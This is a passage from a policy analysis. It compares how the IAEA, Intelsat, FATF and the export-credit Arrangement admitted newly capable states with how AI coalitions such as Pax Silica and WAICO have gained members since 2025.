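The matter is hard to settle by studying capital flows, because if a government expects banks to withdraw and changes its law in time, its capital flows may hardly move even though fear of the banks caused the change. A fall in investment after a listing is also ambiguous, since investors may be reacting to the same poor governance that the reviewers noticed. Fear of losing business would explain the speed of the first reforms, but embarrassment would explain it about as well. An AI agency that relied on companies to shun uncertified states would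 be taking a risk on a mechanism that researchers still dispute in finance.

### Laws on paper

Critics can object that this kind of pressure produces laws that nobody applies and resentment of the states that demanded them. A government that had no say in a standard may adopt it to escape the list and then do as little as possible. Myanmar is a partial example. The task force imposed counter-measures in November 2003 because Myanmar had no adequate law on helping foreign investigators. Myanmar passed a law in April 2004, but FATF's *Annual Review of Non-Cooperative Countries or Territories* (2004) reported serious deficiencies in it, and the task force kept the counter-measures in place.

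The task force's defenders can reply that it looked beyond the text of laws. It refused to take the first seven reformers off its list as soon as they passed new laws. Nauru came off only after abolishing 400 shell banks, which have no real office or staff, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Blacklist shrinks to two*. The jurisdictions also had the right to comment on a draft report, though this did not give them a vote.

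This reply answers the charge of paper compliance better than it answers the resentment. The task force could tolerate resentment because few of the states it listed could do its members much harm. The Bahamas and Nauru could not offer the world an alternative banking system. China and India, by contrast, could have undone much of the ozone treaty's progress, and they received money and technology under it, while developing countries as a group got half the seats on the committee that spent the money.

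The spread of AI capability would give states more bargaining power with an agency. The agency could probably treat a state that only rents AI as the Financial Action Task Force treated small financial centres, with a regional body, an assessment and a warning. Once that state could train or publish a dangerous model, the agency's members would have to bargain with it, as the parties to the ozone treaty did with China. It might ask for more if they had already spent years pressing it to obey rules it had no part in writing. The members would therefore do better to offer terms before a state becomes capable, when it would accept less.

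### What an AI club could withhold

The ozone parties and the task force's members controlled access to markets that outsiders needed and could not replace. South Korea had nowhere else to sell electronics on the scale of the United States and Europe, and a small financial centre could not survive without foreign banks. The pressure did not depend on keeping the controlled activity secret or difficult, since South Korea could make its own CFCs and anyone can launder money.

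In AI, the obvious things to withhold are the best models, cloud computing and chips. Withholding models would probably be the weakest penalty, because a state that loses access to the leading hosted models can download an open-weight one that is usually only months behind. Losing access would hurt more just after an unusually large advance, or if the members agreed to stop publishing weights.

Cloud computing gives the members more control, because the provider can end the service at once and the customer keeps no hardware. The threat to cut off access works best against states that have never bought many chips of their own. Using it once would make it weaker the next time, because a state that expects to be threatened has a reason to build its own data centre, as China has had a reason to build its own chips. The threat would also fail if another provider would take the customer. An outsider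 turned away by American companies could go to Chinese ones unless both governments enforced the same rule.

Chips are harder to replace than refrigerator coolant or foreign banking partners, but they last for years after delivery. A refrigerator factory needs a steady supply of coolant, and a bank needs foreign partners for every international payment. Suppose an outside state already owns enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold capability takes 10^26. A ban on all further sales would delay that state by one year if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, or by about two years if it falls threefold. The same ban would keep the state away from the frontier for much longer, because the leaders keep buying chips. Chip bans therefore suit a frontier agency better than a threshold agency.

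Using chips and models as rewards creates a further problem. The ozone fund paid for substitutes that helped countries stop using CFCs, whereas more chips could help a newcomer train the system that the agency wanted to prevent. Members could instead offer supervised computing in their own data centres, which they could withdraw, but an applicant worried about dependence would value that less. India had the same worry about imported chemicals. Pfluger also points out that replacing CFCs cost little and that consumers hardly noticed. A government asked to give up a militarily useful AI capability may have no substitute and could demand a far larger payment.

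South Korea's case suggests that members should also consider restricting access to their markets for other goods. The spread of AI makes refusing to sell chips or models less effective, but it does not directly reduce an exporter's need for American, European or Chinese customers. Members could refuse AI services from uncertified countries, as Ho and colleagues suggest, because customs officials or regulators can usually identify the company selling a service. Goods designed using a forbidden model would be much harder to identify, because a car or a software program may carry no trace of the model, just as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs carried no trace of them. To punish that use, members would have to restrict a state's ordinary exports as a whole.

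Broad trade penalties would hurt the members' own importers, and the members would have to agree on them. The United States and Europe could threaten South Korea's electronics industry because both had joined the Montreal Protocol and the industry had no third market of similar size. An AI agency founded by the United States and China would have even more buying power if both closed their markets to the same state. If one kept buying from a state that the other wanted to punish, that state would still have a very large customer and little reason to join.

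## How the IAEA, Intelsat and the export credit club met new capable states

A state will probably ask for less if an agency offers it terms before it becomes capable. We can check this against the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because the states that drafted its rules brought in others while few had nuclear technology. Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, and the export credit club, a group of governments that limits subsidised export loans, both began with the leaders in their field and later dealt with states that had caught up. The founders of the IAEA and Intelsat tied some seats or votes to technical progress or to use, so that these could change as the technology spread, but the export credit club had no such rule.

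### How eight drafters became twelve

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would store nuclear material and distribute it for peaceful uses. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account from October 1956, describes how the United States chose its partners. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a ban on using nuclear weapons, so in summer 1954 the United States went ahead without the Soviets. American officials approached Britain and Canada, then France and the two main uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa, and finally Australia and Portugal, which also produced uranium. All eight countries, including the United States, could supply the agency with technology or material.

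The Americans soon considered adding Brazil and India. They knew the group's make-up would cause trouble at the UN, because it had no member from Latin America and only Australia and South Africa to represent Asia and Africa. But they thought eight members were already a lot for drafting a text, so they added no more.

In the autumn of 1955, the suppliers negotiating the IAEA's charter, the Statute, changed their minds about admitting other states to the talks. At the UN General Assembly, states that expected to join the agency complained that they had too little say in the charter. The Soviet Union had by then agreed to negotiate and was calling for a meeting of experts. To keep Moscow from taking the initiative, Washington invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. The Soviet Union was already helping other countries with nuclear programmes, so excluding it would have left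 a rival supplier outside. India and Brazil seem to have been invited more because of the complaints, which makes this an early case of legitimacy pressure working on a club of suppliers.

### What early admission cost

The main concession was a bigger Board of Governors, the group of states that runs the agency between meetings of the full membership. The draft of August 1955 provided for 16 seats, ten of them for states that contributed technology or nuclear material, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board drawn from the agency's archives. The twelve settled on 23 seats, thirteen for states designated by the Board itself and ten for states elected by the whole membership. Wadsworth (1956), who led the American delegation, told the Secretary of State that it had given up the small Board "reluctantly".

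India wrote the proposal on which the twelve based this compromise, and it also tried to weaken the agency's controls. It wanted the agency's right to enforce them to come from a separate agreement with each recipient instead of from the Statute, which would have made the agency bargain for that right each time. It also wanted recipients to keep any spare bomb-usable material their reactors produced.

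The Americans lost very little to these objections. When the group split, the vote was usually nine to three, with India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union in the minority. The twelve adopted stronger inspection powers than the eight had proposed, partly because India had asked for a postponement and American officials spent the extra weeks tightening the text. Wadsworth counted at least 13 of the 23 Board members as certain to work with Washington.

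More than eighty states then met in New York in September and October 1956. Mayhew counts 86, and *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, counts 82. The twelve had agreed to defend their text, and they succeeded. A proposal to guarantee Africa and the Middle East two elected seats between them failed. South Africa later said the vote was tied. Seventy states signed the Statute, which took effect in July 1957.

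Early widening therefore caused little difficulty beyond seven extra seats and some reservations from India. But the IAEA also required little of its members. It offered them nuclear material and advice, and only those that took its help had to accept its inspections. A state joining an agency that limits AI would have to give something up, so it might ask for more than India did, even if it had no advanced developers yet.

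India's early seat did not restrain it either. India sat on the first Board and kept its place, but still carried out a nuclear test in 1974. The founders had to concede little to bring India in early, but they did not ask it to give up the bomb.

### Seats for the most advanced states

While drafting, the eight considered giving votes in proportion to each state's contributions, but dropped the idea because their experts thought contributions too hard to value. They also considered naming the United States, Britain, France and Canada as permanent members of the Board. According to the State Department, they rejected this partly because they expected quite a few other states to develop important nuclear programmes over the years, and because all eight wanted permanent seats.

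Article VI of the IAEA Statute set criteria for Board seats instead of naming the countries that would hold them. Each year the outgoing Board designated the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including uranium production. The Statute also divided the world into eight regions, and the Board designated the most advanced member in any region that had none of the five. In 1957 the first five seats went to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, and the regional seats went to Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan. Three more designated seats went to other uranium producers and a supplier of technical help.

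States that caught up got seats on the IAEA Board because the members added seats for the "most advanced", and the states they caught up with kept theirs. In principle, a state that overtook Canada could have taken its seat, but nine of the ten states on the 1957 list still held designated seats in 1963 and 1973. The tenth, Brazil, lost its place to Argentina and then regained it. An American delegate admitted in 1969 that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members". West Germany and Italy also held designated seats by 1973, after an amendment raised the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine. The same amendment abolished the three seats for other suppliers, so the total number of designated seats fell from thirteen to twelve.

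China's entry was the easiest. When the People's Republic joined in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to recommend one more designated seat, and the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, approved it that autumn. China has sat on the Board ever since. The amendment adding the seat did not take effect until 28 December 1989, according to the IAEA's *Statute* (1956).

This fits poorly with the claim that members must concede more to a state they admit late, since China had tested a bomb twenty years earlier. The delay came mostly from a dispute over which government represented China. In 1954 the United States refused to attend any conference on the subject with the communist government, and in 1956 the twelve voted down a Soviet proposal to give that government a seat. Once the dispute was over, the formula left little to negotiate. The wait may have harmed the members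 more than giving China a seat did, because China could export nuclear technology from the mid-1970s and was outside the agency for about the next ten years.

### Why later enlargements of the Board stalled

States without advanced programmes had to compete for the elected seats, and have done much worse since the 1970s. The dates below come from Mayhew, except the dates when amendments took effect, which come from IAEA documents.

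| Change to the Board | First pressed | Approved | In force | Size of Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more elected seats, to help Africa and the Middle East | 1960 | 1961 | 1963 | 23 to 25 |
| More elected seats, and nine "most advanced" members | 1968 | 1970 | 1973 | 25 to 34 |
| A designated seat for China | 1984 | 1984 | 1989 | 34 to 35 |
| Five more designated seats and three more elected | 1977 | 1999 | Not by 2025 | 35 to 43 |

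The 1973 enlargement followed a change in the agency's work. The NPT required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, and in 1968 those states held a conference that called for a more representative Board. The General Conference approved the amendment by 54 votes to 9, over Soviet-bloc objections that it gave Western Europe too many permanent seats. An AI agency that began by publishing standards and later took up inspections might face similar pressure to enlarge its Board, because states that had ignored the Board would then want seats on it.

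In 1977 five countries asked for more elected seats on the IAEA Board for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15% of the Board's seats. The United States and Britain thought the Board was already large enough, and the argument lasted 22 years. An amendment passed in 1999, but it needs acceptance by two-thirds of all members to take effect. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 members had accepted it. Acceptances have averaged one a year since 2017, while new members have raised the target by about 1.3 a year since 2007, so at those rates the amendment will never take effect.

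It also needs 90% approval for a list assigning every member to a region. Members have been unable to agree on one, partly because Arab states would not accept Israel in theirs. Members without a regional group can't stand for election, and twelve still have none. Kazakhstan spent more than thirty years trying to join a group. The Far East group admitted it only after it announced, just before the 2025 General Conference, that it would contest a seat the Philippines expected to fill.

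Enlarging the Board became harder with time. In 1956 twelve governments could settle its size in less than two months. A change now needs formal acceptance from about 120, some of which would gain nothing from it. It became harder because more governments had to consent, most of which had no advanced nuclear technology. An AI agency's founders should therefore settle early how new members get seats, even if they can't yet say which states those will be.

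Existing members could also give newcomers a temporary place. After the IAEA's General Conference had twice failed to elect an African country to the Board, Britain proposed inviting two African states to join the Board's discussions without a vote. Ghana and Tunisia did so from 1962. Some members called this "second-class membership", but it took only a year to arrange and needed no amendment to the Statute. An AI agency with a queue of applicants could use the same arrangement to start inspections and consultations before ratification.

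### States the Nuclear Security Summits left out

The IAEA at least offered every state membership, whereas the United States decided whom to invite to the Nuclear Security Summits. These were four meetings of national leaders, the last in 2016, aimed at keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. American officials first thought of inviting 25 states and ended with 53 participants, which the officials estimated controlled almost 98% of the world's nuclear material. Matchett (2018), who interviewed some of the officials involved, credits the summits with removing more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from civilian use.

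Participants had trouble extending their commitments to other states. They put several of them before the IAEA as documents that any member could sign. Only one of the three main documents gained a signature from a state that had not attended the summits. Some delegations objected to any mention of the summits in IAEA statements. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who later headed the agency, said in 2016 that the excluded states saw no reason to take instructions from a club of 53.

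The excluded states might have refused anyway, since some that the United States left out, such as Iran and Cuba, had very different aims from its own. Matchett responds by comparing members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Egypt and Brazil, which attended, avoided strong criticism of the summits, while members that had not attended led the criticism. The comparison is rough, because Washington may have invited the friendlier members. But exclusion also seems to have gained very little, since Laura Holgate, an American official involved, estimated that open invitations would have brought only about ten more states.

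The summits achieved most of their results without the excluded states, because those states held so little of the nuclear material. An AI agency founded by the United States and China could begin with similar coverage, since the two own most of the world's AI computing power. But a given level of AI capability spreads to more states over time, unlike stocks of uranium, so the founders would later need help from some of the states they had offended by excluding them.

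### Intelsat and votes that followed use

In Intelsat, each member's vote depended on its financial stake. The organisation had 19 member countries in 1964, when the United States was far ahead of the others in satellites. Under that year's interim agreement, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1966), members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid towards them. Comsat, a private American company, represented the United States, managed the system and began with 61% of the shares. When each newcomer joined, the other members' shares shrank in proportion, but newcomers could hold no more than 17% in total. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 50.6% (0.83 × 61%).

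The other members accepted an American majority for a limited time. Article IX of the interim agreement committed them to work out permanent arrangements, as *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* explains, and the United States had submitted its ideas by October 1967. Governments met in Washington in February and March 1969, according to the document list of the *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969). They finished the new agreement in August 1971.

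The new terms ended Comsat's majority and its role as manager. Each member's investment and vote now followed its share of satellite traffic, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share kept falling without further negotiation, to roughly a quarter by the mid-1980s. By 1983 Intelsat had 109 members.

The Intelsat negotiators also avoided the rising threshold that has held up the IAEA's amendment. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) records that it came into force on 12 February 1973, once two-thirds of the states that had been parties on the day it opened for signature had accepted it, so new members did not raise the target. If the IAEA had counted only the members it had in 1999, the 68 acceptances would at least have moved the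 amendment toward a fixed target.

Intelsat based votes on use, which did nothing to attract the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could build and launch its own satellites, but it had little telephone traffic with Intelsat's members, so it would have had a tiny vote. In 1971 it founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with eight allies and one vote for each member. An AI agency that based votes on how much AI each country used could make the same mistake, because it would favour large customers and give little influence to a state that could publish a dangerous model but used little AI.

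Members that wanted their own satellites were a greater threat to Intelsat. The 1971 agreement required any member planning a separate international system to consult Intelsat first, to avoid causing it "significant economic harm". But Intelsat could only make recommendations. European and Arab countries set up regional systems, and in 1984 President Reagan declared that separate American systems were in the national interest. PanAmSat, a private American company, launched its first satellite four years later. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat itself into a private company.

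The Reagan administration favoured competition in general, and American companies wanted the business. Those reasons may be enough to explain the decision, but the fall in the American share may also have contributed. A country with 25% of a system loses much less than one with 61% when a competitor takes the system's customers. Letting shares follow use kept the growing members content but gave the founder less reason to protect the organisation. If the founders of an AI agency give away votes as capability spreads, they would probably also have less reason to protect it, even though it would still depend on them to enforce its rules.

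### How China came to lend outside the export credit club

Governments often lend money to foreign buyers of their exports, or guarantee bank loans to them. If governments compete to offer softer terms, taxpayers everywhere pay more and exporters gain little advantage over each other. Rich exporting countries therefore agreed on limits, such as minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* dates their agreement, known as the Arrangement, to 1978. According to the OECD's *Export credits*, the Arrangement now has eleven participants, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

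World trade rules on subsidies permit export credits that keep to the Arrangement's terms, according to *Using official export support in a crisis*, by the Dutch-based think tank ECDPM. ECDPM thinks this once made joining the Arrangement more attractive. However, the permission was of little use to a government that hoped to win contracts by offering better terms than the Arrangement allowed.

Countries such as China, India and Brazil then went from buying machinery to selling it, as TXF's *Consensus still standing*, a trade press article, describes. China was the largest of them. ECDPM reports that lending by such outsiders has reduced the Arrangement's influence. The Arrangement had no mechanism for responding, since it gave no seat to a country whose lending passed a certain level and had no votes to shift as members' shares of world lending fell. To join, China would have had to accept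 limits that its competitors had written.

In 2012 the club's members offered China a better arrangement, and the United States and China launched the International Working Group on Export Credits to write new rules for both sides. As a founder, China could not complain that others had drafted the text without it. *International Working Group on Export Credits (IWG)*, by Italy's export credit agency SACE, lists the United States, China, Brazil and the EU as taking turns in the chair. The group had 18 members, and in 2017 it appointed a secretary general to keep the talks on course.

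The talks still failed, and in November 2020 eleven of the members suspended the technical negotiations. The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Statement on the Temporary Suspension of the Technical Negotiations* (2020) says that after eight years the members still disagreed about disclosing the terms of their loans, covering services as well as goods, and following international standards on debt. Ten of the eleven belong to the Arrangement, and the other is Brazil. China, India, Russia and four other members did not sign the statement. It does not say who had refused what, but Palmer (2020) reports concern in the United States and elsewhere about a surge in Chinese export financing.

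The simplest explanation is that China was doing well without rules. It could see the terms its competitors were allowed to offer, but they could not see China's. The group's former secretary general blamed political tensions for polarising the debate, and relations between Washington and Beijing were getting worse. We can't tell which mattered more. If Arrangement members had approached China in the 1990s, when it was lending far less, it might have settled for less but would have had little reason to join the talks.

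The members then returned to their own rules, agreeing in 2021 to stop supporting exports for coal-fired power stations and finishing a wider reform of the Arrangement in 2023 (European Commission, 2024). A smaller group could still agree on limits, but those limits do not bind the lender that most worried its members.

### What adjusted, and whether that explains the outcomes

| Body | What could change without a new agreement | What the members had to renegotiate | What happened |
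|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Which states counted as "most advanced" | The number of seats | China got a seat at once; other states still wait |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | Investment and votes | Nothing as traffic shifted | Membership grew, but rivals and separate systems appeared |
| Export credit Arrangement | Nothing | Every newcomer's terms | China stayed out and the wider talks stopped |

Newcomers fitted in more easily where some adjustment was possible, but three cases can't show that the adjustment was the reason, especially when we already know how each ended. A state gained nuclear help by joining the IAEA and a cheap share in a satellite system by joining Intelsat, whereas joining the Arrangement meant giving up a way of winning contracts. That difference alone could explain China's choices. It is also a problem for an AI agency, because an agreement to limit training resembles the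 Arrangement more than the other two.

The adjustment could even be a result of easy conditions rather than a cause. The United States expected a friendly majority on the IAEA's first Board, and it held more than half of Intelsat's shares until 1973. Founders who feel safe can accept rules that let others gain influence. The United States and China would probably feel much less safe with each other, and each would closely examine which states a formula was likely to bring in.

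An AI agency would also have to decide what to measure. Intelsat could count telephone circuits. In 1988 the IAEA's members looked for a formula to divide Board seats and tested six, based on the number of states in each region, population, nuclear power, research, uranium production and financial contributions. They concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s a group of experts agreed reasonably well on criteria for the designated seats but not on how to weight them.

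Estimates of China's share of AI computing power range from about 5% to 15%, against 75% for the United States. If the two countries formed an agency and allocated votes by computing power, perhaps the most obvious measure for AI, Washington would hold 83% of the votes even on the higher estimate. Beijing would never accept that, so the founders would more likely take equal votes for themselves and apply a formula only to later members.

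A formula can also reward the wrong thing. If every state that trained a model above the agency's threshold earned a seat, governments would have a reason to train one. Pakistan proposed in 1969 that only states with nuclear weapons should have permanent seats on the IAEA Board, but few other members supported it. The Statute's test of advancement in "the technology of atomic energy" let Japan and West Germany qualify without building a bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to give seats according to the number of advanced chips a state makes or opens to inspection. A state could increase that number without training anything the agency forbids.

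## How AI bodies have gained members since 2025

States have joined the AI bodies formed since 2025 by signing a text, and no AI body is known to allocate seats by chip count or technical progress. None of the new bodies carries out inspections. The United States leads one of these bodies, Pax Silica, which coordinates the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. China leads another, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and aims to widen access to AI, especially for developing countries. Norway and Finland have led an appeal for a third kind of body, which could verify compliance with standards.

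| Text | Signatories | What a signatory takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, about 24 by September 2026 | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 29 at first, 37 two weeks later | Membership of a body that promotes cooperation on AI |
| Norwegian-Finnish appeal, September 2026 | 22 leaders | Nothing |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 members of Pax Silica | Shared definitions and plans for working groups |

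### From seven signatories to about 24

Pax Silica began at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, where participants agreed on a declaration. Singapore's digital ministry describes the declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025). The Washington think tank ITIF lists seven original signatories in its timeline, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026): the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD sent guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

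Qatar signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 January 2026, and the United Arab Emirates planned to sign three days later. India had joined by March, when the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered what India could expect from membership. The largest group joined on 25 June, at another Washington summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten that week. The members The National named at the time include the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan.

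ITIF counted 25 signatories in August, while an explainer on Mondaq, based on the State Department's list, gives 24 countries. The difference may be the EU, which is not a country. By either count, the coalition more than tripled in about eight months.

More countries signed a second text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which had 35 signatories by August. According to MLex's summary, it commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, presented the statement as a declaration that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A coalition whose partners have endorsed that idea would have trouble becoming an agency that limits training.

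### What Washington counted as a capability

Helberg has called Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", in which each country's industrial strengths and companies determine membership, according to Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026). If he is right, this is supplier co-optation, and many members fit that description. South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes materials and machines for chip factories. The two Gulf states have energy and money for data centres. When Kazakhstan joined, Washington pointed to the country's reserves of critical minerals, as Outlook Business reports.

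Other members offer something less specialised. The Philippines is preparing land for an industrial hub, where its development authority hopes for $40 billion to $70 billion of investment and can offer a two-year grace period on lease payments. Helberg's idea of a capability therefore covers almost anything useful to the AI supply chain, which is much broader than the ability to train a system near the frontier. No state that joined after the launch seems to have that ability, so the spread of frontier capability cannot explain why Pax Silica grew.

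The order in which countries joined doesn't closely follow their importance to the supply chain either. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, was not among the first seven. Taiwan, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip, has not signed, presumably because few governments recognise it as a state. Mondaq's explainer describes it as a "participating non-signatory" that endorsed the declaration in a separate joint statement with the American Institute in Taiwan, which handles unofficial US relations with the island. The United States got the most important supplier's cooperation through a side deal, much as the nuclear suppliers traded with India without admitting it to their group.

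Indonesia is also outside the coalition, though it has plenty of nickel and of the sand used to make silicon. China is outside too, though it has more AI capability than any member except the United States. Jewish Insider describes the coalition's purpose as reducing global dependence on China, so Washington could hardly have invited China for its industrial strength. Washington considered only friendly states, and "coalition of capabilities" fairly describes how it chose among them.

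### The states that signed in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reports in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* matches those counts. The other seven are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

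The number of signatories rose from 29 to 37 within two weeks. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Countries that sign an agreement of this kind usually still need to ratify it at home, so the number of full members may be lower for some time.

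WAICO is the clearest case so far of legitimacy pressure producing an organisation. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said a month before the signing that all parties were welcome. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China portrays itself as speaking for developing countries "who are being left behind in the AI race". Most of these countries use AI made elsewhere, so members of a frontier agency would have little to gain by admitting them, but WAICO was open to them immediately.

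Several of the founders also have rivals in Pax Silica. Pakistan signed in Shanghai, while India joined the American coalition. Disagreement between their respective backers, China and the United States, has helped keep both countries out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Two separate AI bodies avoid that deadlock because neither power has to accept the other's candidate. If the United States and China founded an agency together, the deadlock would return.

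States could also come to use WAICO to bypass an international AI agency. The Soviet bloc set up Intersputnik seven years after Intelsat began, but China's WAICO followed Pax Silica by only seven months, before there was an agency to compete with. WAICO does not yet have rules on training that a state could adopt in place of an agency's. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly former Soviet communications authorities, lists objectives such as expanding cooperation, increasing access to AI and promoting its safe use.

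### A study of how fifteen AI instruments admit members

A month before the Shanghai signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed body with fourteen other AI governance instruments, from the EU's AI Act to the African Union's AI strategy. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper's table classifies each instrument by its entry rule. Four screen members by shared values, four are open to any state, three are regional, and three are other clubs. Only one, the OECD's AI principles, screens by capability.

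They also gave each instrument a score for what it emphasises. Sovereignty, development, openness, rights and safety each get 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how much the text stresses them. The first three count as positive and the last two as negative:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel 0. The four instruments that screen by values average −1.25, and the four open ones about +1.1. Guey and colleagues concluded that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine open membership, no test of values and an agenda centred on development.

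The contrast is real but smaller than those averages suggest. Two of the four open instruments are WAICO and a Chinese declaration from 2023 that preceded it. The other two average 0.5. The formula is also skewed toward positive scores, since a text that fully stressed all five themes would score +1, not 0. WAICO's score comes from a founding statement, while several of the others come from negotiated legal texts. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that early declarations tend to be broad, and that they have not yet tested whether other coders would give the same scores.

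The study ends with three expectations, which we can compare with the list of founders. The first was that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. That has happened, and none of the 37 signatories belongs to the OECD.

It also predicted that the founding arrangements would impose no political condition, and they seem not to. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions the purposes of the UN Charter but no test of values, and Brazil and South Africa signed alongside Belarus and Myanmar.

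The last expectation was that membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies launched in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. At least three of the 29 founders (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) have belonged to both, a small but not negligible overlap.

These results don't show why states signed. Guey and colleagues think an organisation that requires only sovereignty will attract many states that feel like guests elsewhere. But the list would probably look much the same if states had signed mainly to please Beijing. The study also offers little evidence about a threshold agency, because none of the fifteen instruments admits members for having acquired a dangerous capability. The OECD's members are mostly rich economies, but membership doesn't depend on whether a state can train AI.

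### Kazakhstan in both bodies

The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the country joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later and is the only state known to have joined both. In January, Helberg had said he was not interested in a "purity test" on ties with China, because anyone who applied one would "quickly run out of friends" (Fortune, 2026).

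By August the State Department had drafted a stricter position. Reuters reported on 14 August that the department had prepared a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The draft, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, warns that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send it or whether the text would change first.

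If the department sends the letter, it will be using mild coercion, since the penalty is losing a place in a non-binding coalition. American investment and advanced chips may pass the test in Barrett's model of trade bans, since outsiders can't easily get them from each other. China's best-known offer, open-weight models, is harder to counter, because anybody can download one without joining WAICO and keep it after leaving.

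The threat also conflicts with the aim of co-opting suppliers. Washington wanted Kazakhstan for its minerals, and Pax Silica would lose them if Kazakhstan chose China. Expelling a supplier for joining a rival does more harm when the supplier is important. Most of the other recipients could obey the letter without giving anything up, since they have not signed in Shanghai and may never have intended to. The letter would probably do more to discourage new second memberships than to end the one that exists.

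If both powers founded the agency, states would at least not have to choose between them. But each founder would already have states on its side, and each might judge applicants by which side they had taken.

### Cutting off foreign users of American models

In the same month that Pax Silica took in its largest group of members, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign users of its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States, according to The National. This order prompted President Macron's complaint. Anthropic said officials feared that the models' security could fail, giving dangerous people access to them. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in technology, and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding".

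The order shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model from the rest of the world very quickly, but it was of little use for recruiting members. According to The National, it made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica states, so Japanese and British users lost access along with Chinese ones. A government that wanted to reward membership would have exempted its partners or offered to restore their access in return for some commitment. The order did neither, so a state that feared a repeat could not have protected itself by joining.

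The order may have strengthened China's case. At a UN meeting on AI in early July, Beijing presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, and the Shanghai signing followed about a week later. But there is no sign that the order persuaded any particular state to sign, and China had announced the organisation a year earlier and was already preparing the launch. The order better supports the Uppsala memo's point that states which depend on foreign AI risk losing access to the best of it without warning. Such states have a reason to want either a say in the supplier's decisions or another supplier, and neither Pax Silica nor WAICO clearly gives them a say.

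### The appeal for an institution that could verify

The governments of Norway and Finland published their appeal on 21 September 2026. Press reports disagree about how many backed it. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), for example, gives 21, while the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The English text confirms the Finnish count. There are two more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. Britain, France, the United States and China did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

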